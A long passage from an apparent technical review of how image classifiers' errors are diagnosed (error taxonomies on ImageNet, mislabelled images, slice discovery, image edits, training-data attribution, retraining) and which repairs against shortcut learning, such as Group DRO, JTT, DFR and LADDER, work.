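The panel had to research some images before reaching a verdict. For example, the network had labelled a plain yellow car a taxi. The panel recognised a bridge in the background, looked up that city's taxis and found that the label was correct.

The categories describe how the predicted class relates to the picture, not what caused the error. A leopard labelled a jaguar counts as a fine-grained error whether the network relied on the spots, the outline or the background. The panel also judged by eye which errors came from the surroundings, without changing the surroundings to see whether the prediction changed.

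Expert review of errors is slow, so Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) automated it in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* and applied it to 962 networks. Their program checks possible explanations from mildest to most severe and stops at the first that fits. It labels an error fine-grained if the predicted class and a correct one belong to the same group of similar classes, out of 161 groups defined by hand. It attributes an error to a spurious correlation if the predicted class is absent from the image but has appeared with one of the image's classes in at least two other images.

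Peychev and colleagues found that other objects in the picture explained up to 60% of the errors counted against ImageNet's original labels. After they excluded these errors and those due to overlapping classes, fine-grained errors made up as much as 88% of the rest for organisms and 50% for man-made objects. Spurious correlations explained up to 15% of the errors on man-made objects in the best networks.

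The 15% is the least reliable of these figures. The panel had attributed 52 of ViT-3B's errors to spurious correlations. The program classified only 7 of them the same way, put 22 in milder categories and left 23 unexplained. It also attributed 24 errors to spurious correlations that the panel had explained in other ways. Some disagreement is inevitable, because an error that fits two categories always goes into the milder one. The program also does not count errors caused by the absence of a usual background, such as failing to recognise a horse on sand. The true share of errors due to shortcuts could therefore be higher or lower.

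### Wrong labels collect among the errors

Those networks and labels are now several years old. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images from scratch. Seven trained annotators drew a box around every object that a person would notice at once. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that showed no ImageNet class, and that a third of the images had more than one correct label. Some mistakes were obvious, such as a suspension bridge labelled "pier", but others took research to confirm. The annotators traced a photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" to a wildlife biologist in Utah to show that the snake was a sidewinder.

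Wrong labels are much more common among a classifier's errors than among images in general. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared the new labels with the answers of 103 networks. One ResNet-50 got about a quarter of the images wrong, and 28% of these had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images (leaving out those where the annotators were unsure). Guo explains the difference with a formula:

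share of wrong labels among the errors = πc / f

Here π is the share of all images with a wrong label, f is the network's error rate, and c is the share of wrongly labelled images on which the network disagrees with the label. For the ResNet-50, these figures imply that c is about 63%. On the other 37% or so, the network predicted the same wrong label and was scored as correct, probably because its training set contained similar mistakes.

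The share of wrong labels was even higher among images that many networks misclassified. All 66 networks in one group got the same 1,892 images wrong, and 61% of these had a wrong label. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several objects. Only 11% showed a single, correctly labelled object. An image that every network misclassifies is therefore more likely to have a wrong label than to be a hard case.

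Whether a label counts as wrong depends partly on who does the labelling. An earlier relabelling, from 2020, found 15.7% of the labels wrong, and the two relabellings agreed on whether the label was right for only 86% of images. But most of the images that all 66 networks misclassified (69%) also had a wrong label according to the 2020 relabelling.

AI models are good enough at finding bad labels to draw up a list of suspects for a person to check. Guo used two vision-language models to check misclassified images. When both models flagged a label as wrong, human annotators agreed 86% of the time, but the two models caught only 68% of the wrong labels. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel (2026) reports that annotators accepted or used a model's answer in about half of the difficult cases.

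When a picture shows several objects, cropping it to one of them can test whether the others caused the error, but cropping can also cause errors. Volkov and colleagues found that EVA-02, a strong transformer, was 91% accurate on whole pictures, 58% on tight crops of single objects, and 78% when they enlarged each crop as far as possible without including another object. If a network misclassifies a picture of an ox beside a barn but recognises the ox once the barn is cropped out, the barn probably caused the error. If the network also fails on the crop, the test is much less informative, because the cropping may have caused the second failure.

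### Most images are unusual in some way

A misclassified image often has something odd about it, and it is tempting to blame the oddity. In *ImageNet-X* (2023), Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues measured which oddities go with errors. Annotators compared each validation image with three typical images of its class and marked which of 16 factors differed, such as pose, background, colour or lighting. For each factor, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues then computed

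error ratio = (error rate on images with the factor) / (error rate on all images)

If a network misclassifies 20% of all images but 40% of those with a partly hidden object, its error ratio for that factor is 2.

Pose and background each differed from the typical images in about 80% of cases. An unusual background in a misclassified image is therefore weak evidence that the background caused the error, since most correctly classified images have one too. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues counted only the main difference in each image, the factors most associated with errors were texture, subcategory (such as an unusual breed) and objects blocking the view. The pattern was similar across 2,200 networks.

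The original labels were also least accurate for the factors on which the networks did worst. Some of the networks' apparent errors on unusual breeds may therefore be labelling mistakes by annotators who did not recognise the breed.

### Why position alone cannot identify the cause

Even for a genuine error, an image's position in the representation space is compatible with more than one cause. If every white animal in a dataset stands on sand and every brown one on grass, a network that uses only colour and a network that uses only the background could place every image at the same point. No measurement on these images, including distances, neighbours and clusters, could then tell the two networks apart. Testing them on an image of a white horse on grass would distinguish them, because they would place it differently.

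Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues created a similar situation with real networks in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2022). Representational similarity analysis is a popular way to compare two networks, or a network and a brain. It measures the distance between every pair of images in each system and correlates the two sets of distances. A high correlation means the two systems arrange the images similarly, and researchers have often taken this as a sign that the systems also process images similarly.

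Dujmović and colleagues trained one VGG16 network on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and a second on copies in which the location of a single added pixel revealed the class. They placed the pixels close together for classes that were close together in the first network's representation space. The second network classified images perfectly when they had the pixel but did little better than guessing when they didn't, so it relied on the pixel alone. Yet on images with the pixel, its arrangement of them matched the first network's about as well as two normally trained networks match each other. On images without the pixel, the match was poor.

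In another experiment, a network that relied on a small added patch matched the activity of neurons in a monkey's visual cortex as well as a normally trained network did.

Dujmović and colleagues had to choose the pixel locations deliberately to get this result. They also compared whole systems, whereas a diagnosis usually concerns one image or a small group. But cues in ordinary photographs can be correlated without deliberate design. Dogs and cats resemble each other in shape, colour and texture, and differ from aeroplanes in all three, so networks that rely on different cues could still arrange these classes similarly. The poor match on images without the pixel suggests testing the network on images that separate the possible causes.

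### People often name the wrong attribute

Slice discovery algorithms group errors, but someone still has to work out what the images in a group have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how well people do this. They trained a network to detect everyday objects in photographs and collected 60 sets of 20 images. The algorithms Domino and PlaneSpot produced 20 sets each, and the other 20 were random samples of errors. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 sets and, for each one, described a group of images on which they thought the network did badly, such as "broccoli on pizza". There were 180 hypotheses in total, three for each set.

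Johnson and colleagues then looked for other images that fitted each description. They found enough to check 136 of the hypotheses, and called one correct if the network's accuracy on the matching images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on the object in general:

| Source of the images | Correct hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |
| All | 51% |

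Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Some conclusions may be wrong, because a check could use as few as 15 images, and an accuracy of 50% measured on 15 images has a standard error of 13 points.

In the 40 sets from the two algorithms, descriptions that fitted more of the images were barely more likely to be correct. The correlation between the number of matching images and the correctness of the hypothesis was only 0.06. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all hypotheses about these sets.

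Johnson and colleagues argue convincingly that because the algorithms search for similar images with many errors, they can pick out just the failures from a group that the network usually classifies correctly. Twenty misclassified giraffes behind fences look like a clear pattern, even if the network recognises 95% of all giraffes behind fences.

The students also disagreed. All three gave the same explanation for only 25% of the sets from the algorithms, and they gave three different explanations for 30%. Even a correct hypothesis showed only that a group had many errors, not that the described attribute caused them.

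### Testing on new images

There are four main ways to test a suspected cause, and I will apply each to the same invented error. A classifier has mistaken a horse on a beach for a camel. The photograph is correctly labelled "horse" and contains no camel. In the representation space, it lies among images of camels, most of which stand on sand, so we suspect that the classifier uses sand as a shortcut. But the horse has a rider, whose outline could look like a hump, so a shape confusion is also possible.

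The weakest test is to collect new images with the suspected attribute, in this case horses on sand. We have to choose them for that attribute, whether or not the classifier gets them right. Otherwise we repeat the mistake from the example of giraffes behind fences.

*UNMASK* (2026), which looks for shortcuts in text classifiers, uses a formal version of this test that also works for images. It compares two rates:

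- r₁, how often the classifier answers "camel" when sand is present but the true class is something else
- r₀, how often it answers "camel" when there is no sand

If the first rate is significantly higher, the suspicion survives. Suppose the classifier labels 30 of 100 horses on sand as camels, but only 4 of 100 horses on grass. The overall rate is r = 0.17, and the test statistic is

z = (r₁ − r₀) / √(r(1 − r)(1/100 + 1/100)) = 0.26 / 0.053 = 4.9

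Anything above about 1.64 is significant at the 5% level, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The rider is still a possible one, because people often photograph horses on beaches with riders. To check, we can split the images by both attributes and count the horses labelled as camels:

| | With a rider | Without a rider |
|---|---|---|
| On sand | 24 of 80 (30%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| On grass | 1 of 20 (5%) | 3 of 80 (4%) |

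Riders make almost no difference on either surface, so the rider is probably not the cause. But beach photographs also tend to have brighter light and more distant animals, and we can't split the images by every attribute that might matter. *UNMASK* uses this comparison only to choose suspected shortcuts for a more demanding test.

### Editing one attribute

A stronger test changes the sand and keeps everything else the same. We cut the horse out of its photograph, paste it onto other backgrounds and record the camel's lead over the horse, s_camel − s_horse:

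| Version | Camel's lead |
|---|---|
| Original photograph | 1.8 |
| Horse cut out and pasted back in the same place | 1.7 |
| Different sand | 1.5 |
| Grass | −0.9 |
| Original sand, rider removed | 1.4 |

Only the grass changes the answer. The second and third versions are controls, which show that pasting and a change of scene have little effect by themselves. With a single image, the effect could still come from something specific to this horse or this patch of grass, so the test is worth repeating on a few dozen horses.

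*A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) describes a test of 40 ImageNet classifiers with a strict control for the effect of pasting. The test compares 800 original images with 800 versions that differ only because of the pasting, and excludes any classifier whose number of correct answers changes by more than 8. It also uses half of the classifiers to choose the backgrounds and the other half to measure their effect. This is a sensible precaution, because the background that appears most harmful out of many will look worse than it is if its effect is measured on the same classifiers used to choose it.

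### Generated images can mislead

Image generators can now make such edits from a written instruction, which is much faster than cutting and pasting, but they may change too much or too little. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) measured both problems on pictures of birds and cars. InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits images from instructions, altered the object in 75% to 81% of its edits. If the generator redraws the horse along with the sand, it is hard to tell whether the sand caused a change in the classifier's answer.

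Another editing method, meant to replace the backgrounds in Waterbirds images, often failed to do so. A vision-language model judged 92.5% of the edits successful, but a detector trained to recognise the backgrounds found the right one in only 53% of those accepted edits. Failed edits can make a real cause look weak. If an error disappears in 45 of 100 accepted edits, but only 53 of the 100 changed the background, the rate among successful edits could be as high as 45 out of 53, or 85%.

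Inpainting uses a generator to redraw one region of a picture, but many generators process the whole picture and leave faint traces even in the parts that look untouched. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026), a linear classifier used only the frequencies in the unedited background to distinguish real photographs from inpainted ones, with an AUROC of 0.941. Copying the original background pixels back reduced the AUROC to 0.5, which is no better than guessing. For our horse, this means copying its original pixels back after the generator replaces the sand. A useful control is to have the generator replace the sand with more sand.

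Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) automated the whole process in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*. Their agent, built from a language model, proposes attributes a network may rely on, then generates and edits images to test them. Once it has an explanation, it generates two new sets of images, one with the attribute and one without. If the network's scores for the two sets do not differ enough, the agent revises its explanation and tries again. Its first explanation for one network was that it recognised teddy bears by educational settings. The highest scores came from images of children playing with the bears, so the agent changed its explanation to children playing with them.

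The agent also found that CLIP recognises teachers partly by classroom backgrounds and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. These findings are plausible but less certain than those from careful edits, because two sets of generated pictures can differ in more than the intended attribute. For example, a picture generated with a classroom background may also contain a blackboard, children and a person who is pointing.

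Li and colleagues tested the agent on 130 models they had built with known reliances of 18 types. Its explanations improved over successive rounds of testing. However, these models use a simple rule that lowers the score whenever the attribute they rely on is missing, and real networks rarely work so simply.

### Tracing an error to training images

Editing can show that the classifier uses sand, but not where it learned to. To find out, we can look for the training images that contributed most to the wrong answer. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018) shows how to split a score into one contribution per training image.

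Suppose the training of the head minimises the average loss plus a penalty λ|w|² on its weights, with no biases. At the minimum, a small change in the weights makes no difference to the total, so the pull of the training images must exactly balance the penalty:

(1/n) Σ_i (p_ic − y_ic) z_i + 2λw_c = 0

Here n is the number of training images, z_i is the vector of image i, p_ic is the probability that the network gives it for class c, and y_ic is 1 if c is its label and 0 otherwise. Solving for w_c gives

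w_c = Σ_i α_ic z_i, where α_ic = (y_ic − p_ic) / 2λn

The score of a new image with vector z is therefore

s_c = w_c · z = Σ_i α_ic (z_i · z)

Each term is the contribution of one training image. It is large if the network did not fit that image's label well and the image's vector is similar to the new image's vector. When the dot product is positive, training images from class c raise the score and images from other classes lower it.

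For example, suppose 2λn = 1 and we are calculating a new image's score for "antelope". A typical antelope in the training set has a probability of 0.98 for that class and a dot product of 20 with the new image, so it adds 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 to the score. Another training picture, labelled "elephant", shows an elephant with some antelopes. If the network gives this picture a probability of 0.3 for "antelope" and its dot product with the new image is 10, the picture subtracts 0.3 × 10 = 3, which cancels the contributions of seven typical antelopes.

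Training labels seem to have contributed to errors in a ResNet-50 that Yeh and colleagues trained to recognise animals. (Because the network was already trained, they fitted a new head to its own probabilities instead of the labels y.) The network misclassified 15 of 181 antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among those that lowered the antelope score most. All four contained antelopes but were labelled as another animal, such as a zebra or an elephant.

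This is a good lead that would have been hard to find from the misclassified images alone, but it doesn't fully explain the errors. A training image has the same α for every new image, so the four pictures probably lowered the scores of many antelopes that the network classified correctly. They also don't explain why the network answered "deer" instead of "elephant", so the likeness between antelopes and deer must have played a part.

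If sand caused the error on the horse on the beach, we would expect training images of camels on sand to raise its camel score most. If camels on grass raise it just as much, sand is a less likely cause. Tracing is a calculation on a finished network, so it is weaker evidence that the classifier uses sand than a good edit is. It is mainly useful for identifying which training images to change in the next test.

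### Retraining without the suspected cause

If an imbalance in the training data caused the error, removing the imbalance and training again should make the error less common. This is the strongest test of where an error came from, because it changes the suspected cause directly. O'Mahony and colleagues did the reverse, adding in steps a link between shape and position to their training images.

Yeh and colleagues used retraining to test whether their method finds the training images that matter. They swapped 40% of the labels on pictures of cars and horses, which reduced a simple classifier's accuracy to 55%. They then corrected a share of the labels, starting with the images that had the largest α, and trained the classifier again. Accuracy rose more than when they chose the images at random or with influence functions. But few real datasets have so many wrong labels, and nobody retrained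 the animal classifier without the four misleading antelope pictures.

Retraining needs controls too. Suppose we add 200 horses on sand to the training set and the classifier then recognises our horse. The extra horses might have helped simply because there were more of them, so we should also train a version with 200 extra horses on grass. An image near the border between two classes can also change its label from one training run to the next, even with identical data. It is therefore best to train each version several times:

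| Training set | Runs that label the horse a camel |
|---|---|
| Original | 9 of 10 |
| 200 more horses on grass | 8 of 10 |
| 200 more horses on sand | 2 of 10 |

These results would be strong evidence that the lack of horses on sand caused the error. They would not rule out riders as the cause, since many of the new beach photographs would include them, but the edited images have already made that explanation unlikely.

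The two tests can also disagree. If replacing the sand corrects the error but retraining does not, the classifier uses sand but may not have learned to do so from this training set. Many classifiers start from a network trained on other images, and that network may already have linked sand with camels. If retraining corrects the error but replacing the sand does not, the new photographs may have helped for another reason, perhaps because they showed horses in brighter light or from further away.

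## Which repairs work against shortcuts and shape confusions, and does the diagnosis help to choose them?

Retraining on different images can repair a classifier as well as test a diagnosis. Most repairs for shortcuts raise accuracy on the worst group considerably, but there is much less evidence on repairs for shape confusions. Knowing which attribute a classifier relies on clearly helps to choose a repair, but knowing which layers seemed responsible for the errors did not help in an exhaustive test on CIFAR-10.

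### Giving rare groups more weight

The earlier training set had 3,800 brown horses, 200 white horses, 3,800 white birds and 200 brown birds. If a classifier places white horses among the birds because of their colour, we can try to repair it by balancing the groups. We can either drop images until each group has 200, or keep them all and count each white horse and brown bird 19 times. The first method discards 90% of the data. With the second, a large network can still rely on colour and memorise the 400 exceptions.

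Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues tested on Waterbirds and CelebA, adjusts the weights during training. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, while Group DRO minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over θ: max_g L_g(θ), where L_g(θ) = (1/n_g) Σ ℓ_i(θ)

Here θ is the network's weights, n_g is the number of images in group g, and the sum runs over those images. Training on only the worst group at each step would be unstable, so the usual algorithm trains on all groups and gives each a weight q_g. After every step it multiplies q_g by exp(ηL_g) and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose the loss is 1.2 for white horses and 0.1 for brown horses, and η is 0.01. If the losses stay the same for 100 steps, the weight of white horses grows to three times that of brown horses.

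A large network can memorise the training data and bring every group's training loss close to zero, and then no group's loss is clearly higher than the others'. Group DRO therefore needs early stopping or a strong penalty on large weights. An optional refinement adds C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group, because small groups tend to generalise worse. With C = 1, this adds 0.13 for the 56 water birds on land in Waterbirds and 0.02 for the 3,498 land birds on land.

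Group DRO is suitable when the diagnosis points to an attribute that we can label in every training image. JTT (Just Train Twice, 2021) uses errors instead of those labels. It trains a first network only briefly, because a fully trained one would make hardly any errors on its training images. It then collects the training images that this network misclassifies and counts them several times when training a second network. In the example, a first network that relied on colour would misclassify exactly the 200 white horses and 200 brown birds, so counting each of them 19 times would balance the groups.

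JTT works best when most errors come from one shortcut. It also gives more weight to mislabelled images, which are common among errors. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) addresses this with KNN-RAD, which corrects labels using each image's neighbours in the representation space and then retrains the head. This could give misplaced images the wrong labels. In the earlier example, 86% of a white horse's neighbours were birds, so a vote among them would relabel the horse as a bird.

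JTT also depends on group labels more than it first appears to, because they help in choosing how long to train the first network and how much weight to give its errors. In *SAGE* (2026), JTT's worst-group accuracy on CelebA is 81.1% with group labels for the validation images and 40.6% without any group labels. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues got about 40.6% from ordinary training. In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), even the methods that train without group labels use them to select the final network.

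### Retraining only the head

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson introduced deep feature reweighting (DFR) in 2022. It freezes the network and trains a new head on a small set with equal numbers of images from each group. This resembles the class-balanced retraining of Kang and colleagues, but balances groups instead of classes. DFR works best when the network has not already trained on those images.

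DFR can work only if the vectors still encode the true cue. They do in the earlier example, where each animal's vector (2.94c, 1.10s) includes both the colour c and the outline s. If the network had discarded the outline and produced (2.94c, 0), a white horse and a white bird would have the same vector. Any head would then give them the same label and get one of the two groups entirely wrong. Networks often keep the true cue because it still lowers the training loss a little, even when it rarely changes the answer.

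A linear probe trained on group-balanced images can show whether the cue is present in the representation. That probe is also a DFR head, so testing the diagnosis takes no more work than making the repair.

Other repairs use the direction of the shortcut in the representation space. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe two of them. Both can find this direction by subtracting the mean vector of white horses from that of brown horses. Using a single class matters, because the difference would otherwise include what separates horses from birds. The first method, P-ClArC, scales the direction to a vector v of length 1 and gives every image the same position along it:

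z′ = z − v (v · (z − r))

where r is a reference point, such as the mean of the white horses. In the example this leaves only the outline to distinguish the animals. Their first coordinate is now always −2.94, however, so the old head would call them all birds and needs retraining. P-ClArC also damages the true cue if it points in a similar direction to the shortcut. The second method, RR-ClArC, does not move the vectors directly. It retrains the network with a penalty on how strongly the scores respond to movement along v.

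### Repairs based on discovered slices

Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, combined slice discovery with head retraining, so that nobody has to label the groups. Their method works as follows:

1. It learns a mapping from the classifier's vectors to CLIP's space, or to a medical equivalent for X-rays and mammograms.
2. For each class, it subtracts the mean mapped vector of the misclassified images from that of the correctly classified ones, and finds the captions or medical reports closest to the difference.
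3. A language model reads these texts and proposes attributes that the classifier may rely on, such as water behind a water bird.
4. The method estimates which held-out images have each attribute by comparing them with sentences that describe it.
5. For each attribute, it trains a new head on held-out images balanced for that attribute.
6. For a new image, it uses the head whose attribute matches the image best.

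These are the worst-group accuracies that Ghosh and colleagues report for a ResNet-50, next to those listed in *SAGE*, in per cent:

| Repair | Group labels | Waterbirds (Ghosh) | CelebA (Ghosh) | Waterbirds (*SAGE*) | CelebA (*SAGE*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 69.1 | 62.2 | – | – |
| JTT | validation images | 84.5 | 87.2 | 86.7 | 81.1 |
| Group DRO | training and validation images | 87.1 | 88.1 | 89.9 | 88.9 |
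| DFR | validation images | 88.2 | 87.1 | 92.9 | 88.3 |
| LADDER | none | 91.4 | 88.9 | – | – |

Any of these repairs is much better than none, but their ranking is uncertain. DFR's accuracy on Waterbirds differs by almost 5 points between the two comparisons, which is more than LADDER's lead over DFR in the first. The repairs also lowered average accuracy on CelebA, from 94.1% to between 89% and 92%.

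LADDER's advantage was larger on medical images. In one set of mammograms, the worst group was abnormal cases without calcifications (small calcium deposits). LADDER raised performance on this group from 45.6% to 82.5%, while DFR raised it to 68.1%. The results also depend on the type of network. For a transformer trained on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 51.2%. JTT and Group DRO made little difference to it, while DFR raised it to 76.2% and LADDER to 84.5%.

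Ghosh and colleagues also applied LADDER's repair to slices found by Domino and by another method, FACTS. On photographs, X-rays and mammograms, worst-group accuracy was higher with LADDER's own slices. Since only the slices changed, this is fairly direct evidence that a better diagnosis leads to a better repair. The comparison probably favours LADDER somewhat, because Ghosh and colleagues designed the repair for attributes described in words.

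### When the rare groups are tiny

Delzer and Bender tested repairs on much smaller training sets. Most had 800 training images, with only 8 in each rare group, and a shortcut that held for 98% of the images in one or both classes. In one dataset, Squares, the class depends on the brightness of a small square and the shortcut is the brightness of the background. In the others shown here, the shortcuts are a watermark on smiling faces, the gender of blond people, and the colours that two hospitals' equipment gave to tissue images. These are some of the worst-group accuracies, in per cent:

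| Dataset | No repair | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, both classes affected | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 | 37.3 | 53.6 | 88.3 |
| Smiling, one class affected | 1.0 | 1.5 | 42.7 | 14.3 | 65.4 | 84.4 |
| Blond, both classes affected | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 | 38.8 | 55.8 | 52.1 |
| Tissue, both classes affected | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 | 62.6 | 68.7 | 45.9 |
| Tissue, one class affected | 42.1 | 60.5 | 75.6 | 65.3 | 54.9 | 36.2 |

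CFKD (counterfactual knowledge distillation) uses an image generator to alter each image until the classifier's prediction changes. A teacher then judges whether the class itself has changed. For example, if a face still isn't smiling but now has a bolder watermark, CFKD adds the altered image to the training set with the label "not smiling". CFKD then retrains the head.

CFKD had the highest worst-group accuracy on four of the nine datasets in the study, but it had information that the other methods lacked, because its teacher was a network trained on balanced groups, used in place of a human expert. Bender is also one of CFKD's developers.

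On Squares, the network's vectors must have encoded the brightness of the square, because CFKD reached 88.3% by retraining only the head. DFR failed on the same network, but it used just 32 images, all of them training images that the network already classified correctly, so they provided little training signal for changing the head. A failed attempt at DFR is therefore weak evidence that the features are missing, unless it used enough new images.

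The validation sets had only two images per rare group, so accuracy on such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which makes it hard to choose settings or decide when to stop training. Delzer and Bender also tried to find the groups automatically by clustering heat maps of the pixels that the network relied on, but they got usable labels for only five of the nine datasets.

### Changing colour, texture or background

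Another repair alters the training images so that the shortcut no longer predicts the class. We can recolour animals at random, paste them onto other backgrounds, or repaint pictures with the textures of paintings. We need to know what kind of shortcut the classifier uses, but not which images contain it.

In the example with horses and birds, suppose we recolour a share r of the animals, half of them brown and half white. Colour then matches the class in 0.95 − 0.45r of the images. The classifier relies on the outline instead once the match falls below 75%, which requires recolouring at least 45% of the images. But changing an attribute that really does distinguish the classes would do harm, and medical classifiers often need colour.

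Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, tested such changes on ImageNet. They had found a shortcut in the class "carton", where many training images have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, probably because they came from the websites of carton factories. Li and colleagues added a similar watermark to all the validation images to make a test set called ImageNet-W, and a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%.

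They then retrained the head of a ResNet-50 on altered images. The first two numerical columns show the effect of adding the watermark, and the last two show how much accuracy fell with repainted textures and with backgrounds from other classes. All figures are percentage points:

| Change to training images | Overall drop | Rise for cartons | Drop with new textures | Drop with other backgrounds |
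|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4 | 30 | 69.4 | 5.2 |
| Added watermarks | 5.8 | 14 | 69.3 | 5.3 |
| New textures | 25.9 | 36 | 64.0 | 5.7 |
| New backgrounds | 25.0 | 36 | 68.4 | 4.7 |
| All three, separate heads | 6.2 | 10 | 61.0 | 3.8 |

Each change reduced reliance on the attribute it targeted. The effect was large for watermarks but small for textures and backgrounds, perhaps because the rest of the network was frozen.

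Li and colleagues also conclude that reducing one shortcut strengthened others. The evidence for this on ImageNet is weak. The validation set has only 50 pictures of cartons, so the difference between a rise of 30 points and one of 36 is three pictures, and most of the other increases were under one point.

### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

The evidence is much stronger on UrbanCars, a dataset that Li and colleagues built with two shortcuts. The classifier must tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each picture has an urban or rural background and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, the background matches the class in 95% of images, and so does the object. Neither matches in only 0.25% of images.

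The table shows accuracy in per cent, calculated from the drops that Li and colleagues report. The average weights each group by its share of the training data.

| Repair | Average | Background misleading | Object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0 | 91.8 | 69.1 | 39.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7 | 64.3 | 95.2 | 40.8 |
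| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6 | 80.7 | 88.0 | 75.2 |
| DFR, both labels | 89.7 | 79.0 | 82.8 | 44.5 |
| Dropping images, both labels | 71.1 | 66.4 | 70.8 | 64.8 |
| JTT, first network trained for one pass | 95.9 | 87.8 | 82.6 | 55.8 |
| JTT, first network trained for two passes | 94.6 | 71.3 | 89.3 | 42.5 |
| Separate heads | 96.7 | 94.6 | 94.0 | 90.8 |

When Group DRO balanced only the backgrounds, accuracy fell from 86.4% to 69.1% on images with a misleading object. The log-odds from the earlier example help to explain this. Suppose the background and the object each have a weight of 2.94, and the car's shape has a weight of 1.10. If only the object is misleading, it cancels the background and the car's shape decides the answer. If the model stops using the background, the object outweighs the car's shape and the answer is always wrong.

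These results also test how much a diagnosis matters, because the repair is the same and only the labels differ. On images with a misleading background, Group DRO reached 91.8% accuracy with background labels but 64.3% with object labels, which is worse than no repair. Knowing which shortcut caused the errors is therefore very useful. But when both shortcuts were misleading, fixing one still raised accuracy from 28.4% to about 40%, despite the new reliance on the other.

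JTT's results depended on how long its first network trained. After one pass through the data, this network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of balanced validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. Its errors therefore reflected mainly the background after one pass and reflected the object more after two, and the second network improved on a different group in each case.

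Labels for both shortcuts do not fully solve the problem, because the groups become very small. Dropping images until all eight groups were equal left about 1% of the training set, and average accuracy fell to 71.1%. With a third shortcut of the same strength, a class of 4,000 images would be expected to contain only half an image in which all three are misleading. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) lists three basic limits of methods like DFR: groups shrink as shortcuts are added, group labels are hard to get, and a few images cover a group poorly.

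The best repair in the table trains one head on the original images and one on each kind of altered image. On UrbanCars, the altered images have backgrounds or objects swapped between classes. Another small classifier estimates which kind of change a new image resembles and weights the heads to match. Ghosh and colleagues report that LADDER had smaller drops in accuracy than this method on UrbanCars, but its average accuracy was also lower (92.2% against 95.2%). When both the background and the object were misleading, their figures imply 88.4% for LADDER and 89.4% for the separate heads. That is still a good result for LADDER, which was not given the shortcuts in advance.

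### Repairs for shape confusions

None of these comparisons measures whether a repair helps a classifier tell ladles from spoons, so we have to choose a repair mostly by reasoning from the cause of the error.

If two classes share an outline but differ in small parts, higher resolution should help when those parts are too small to see. In a 32 × 32 picture, for example, an iPod that fills half the width is only 16 pixels across. If the classes share parts but differ in how the parts fit together, a network with a larger receptive field may be a better choice, because Kim and colleagues found that receptive field size is linked to shape sensitivity. If the misclassified images have unusual forms, it makes sense to add training images of the two classes. Konforti and colleagues suggested adding more varied 3s for their digit network for this reason, but did not test it.

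Training a network to use shape more in general is less targeted, and results are mixed. In the tests by Li and colleagues, a ResNet-50 trained only on repainted pictures was 60.1% accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, compared with 76.1% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Adding the watermark raised its accuracy on cartons by 52 points, compared with 40 for the ordinary network, perhaps because repainting removes textures but leaves the watermark easy to see. But that difference is only six pictures, and the watermark reduced overall accuracy less in the network trained on repainted pictures than in the ordinary one (17.3 points against 26.7). The newer training recipe that Kim and colleagues tested looks more promising because it greatly improved recognition of pure shapes, though they did not measure how often the network confused classes with similar shapes.

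### Retraining the layers blamed for the errors

Pasichnyk's rule for choosing which layers to retrain was part of an attempt to trace colour, texture and shape errors to particular layers. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 misclassified 452 of the 10,000 test images. Pasichnyk divided the network into seven groups of layers and measured the size of the gradient in each group on these images.

| Layer group | Role, according to Pasichnyk | Gradient size | Example of an error blamed on it |
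|---|---|---|---|
| layer3 | shapes and parts | 10.56 | cat labelled dog, because of its face and fur |
| conv1 | textures and edges | 9.14 | deer labelled dog, because of its brown texture |
| layer2 | simple patterns | 8.58 | ship labelled aeroplane, because of its horizontal shape |
| layer1 | very early features | 7.43 | |
| layer4 | high-level features | 7.38 | |
| bn1 | rescaling after conv1 | 4.99 | |
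| fc | classifier head | 0.86 | |

Pasichnyk called these explanations causal but did not test them by, for example, recolouring the deer. The same three layers also ranked highest in a network trained with a different algorithm, which made 647 errors. Pasichnyk inferred that the ranking depends on the network's design. If so, it may be of little help in finding the causes of individual errors.

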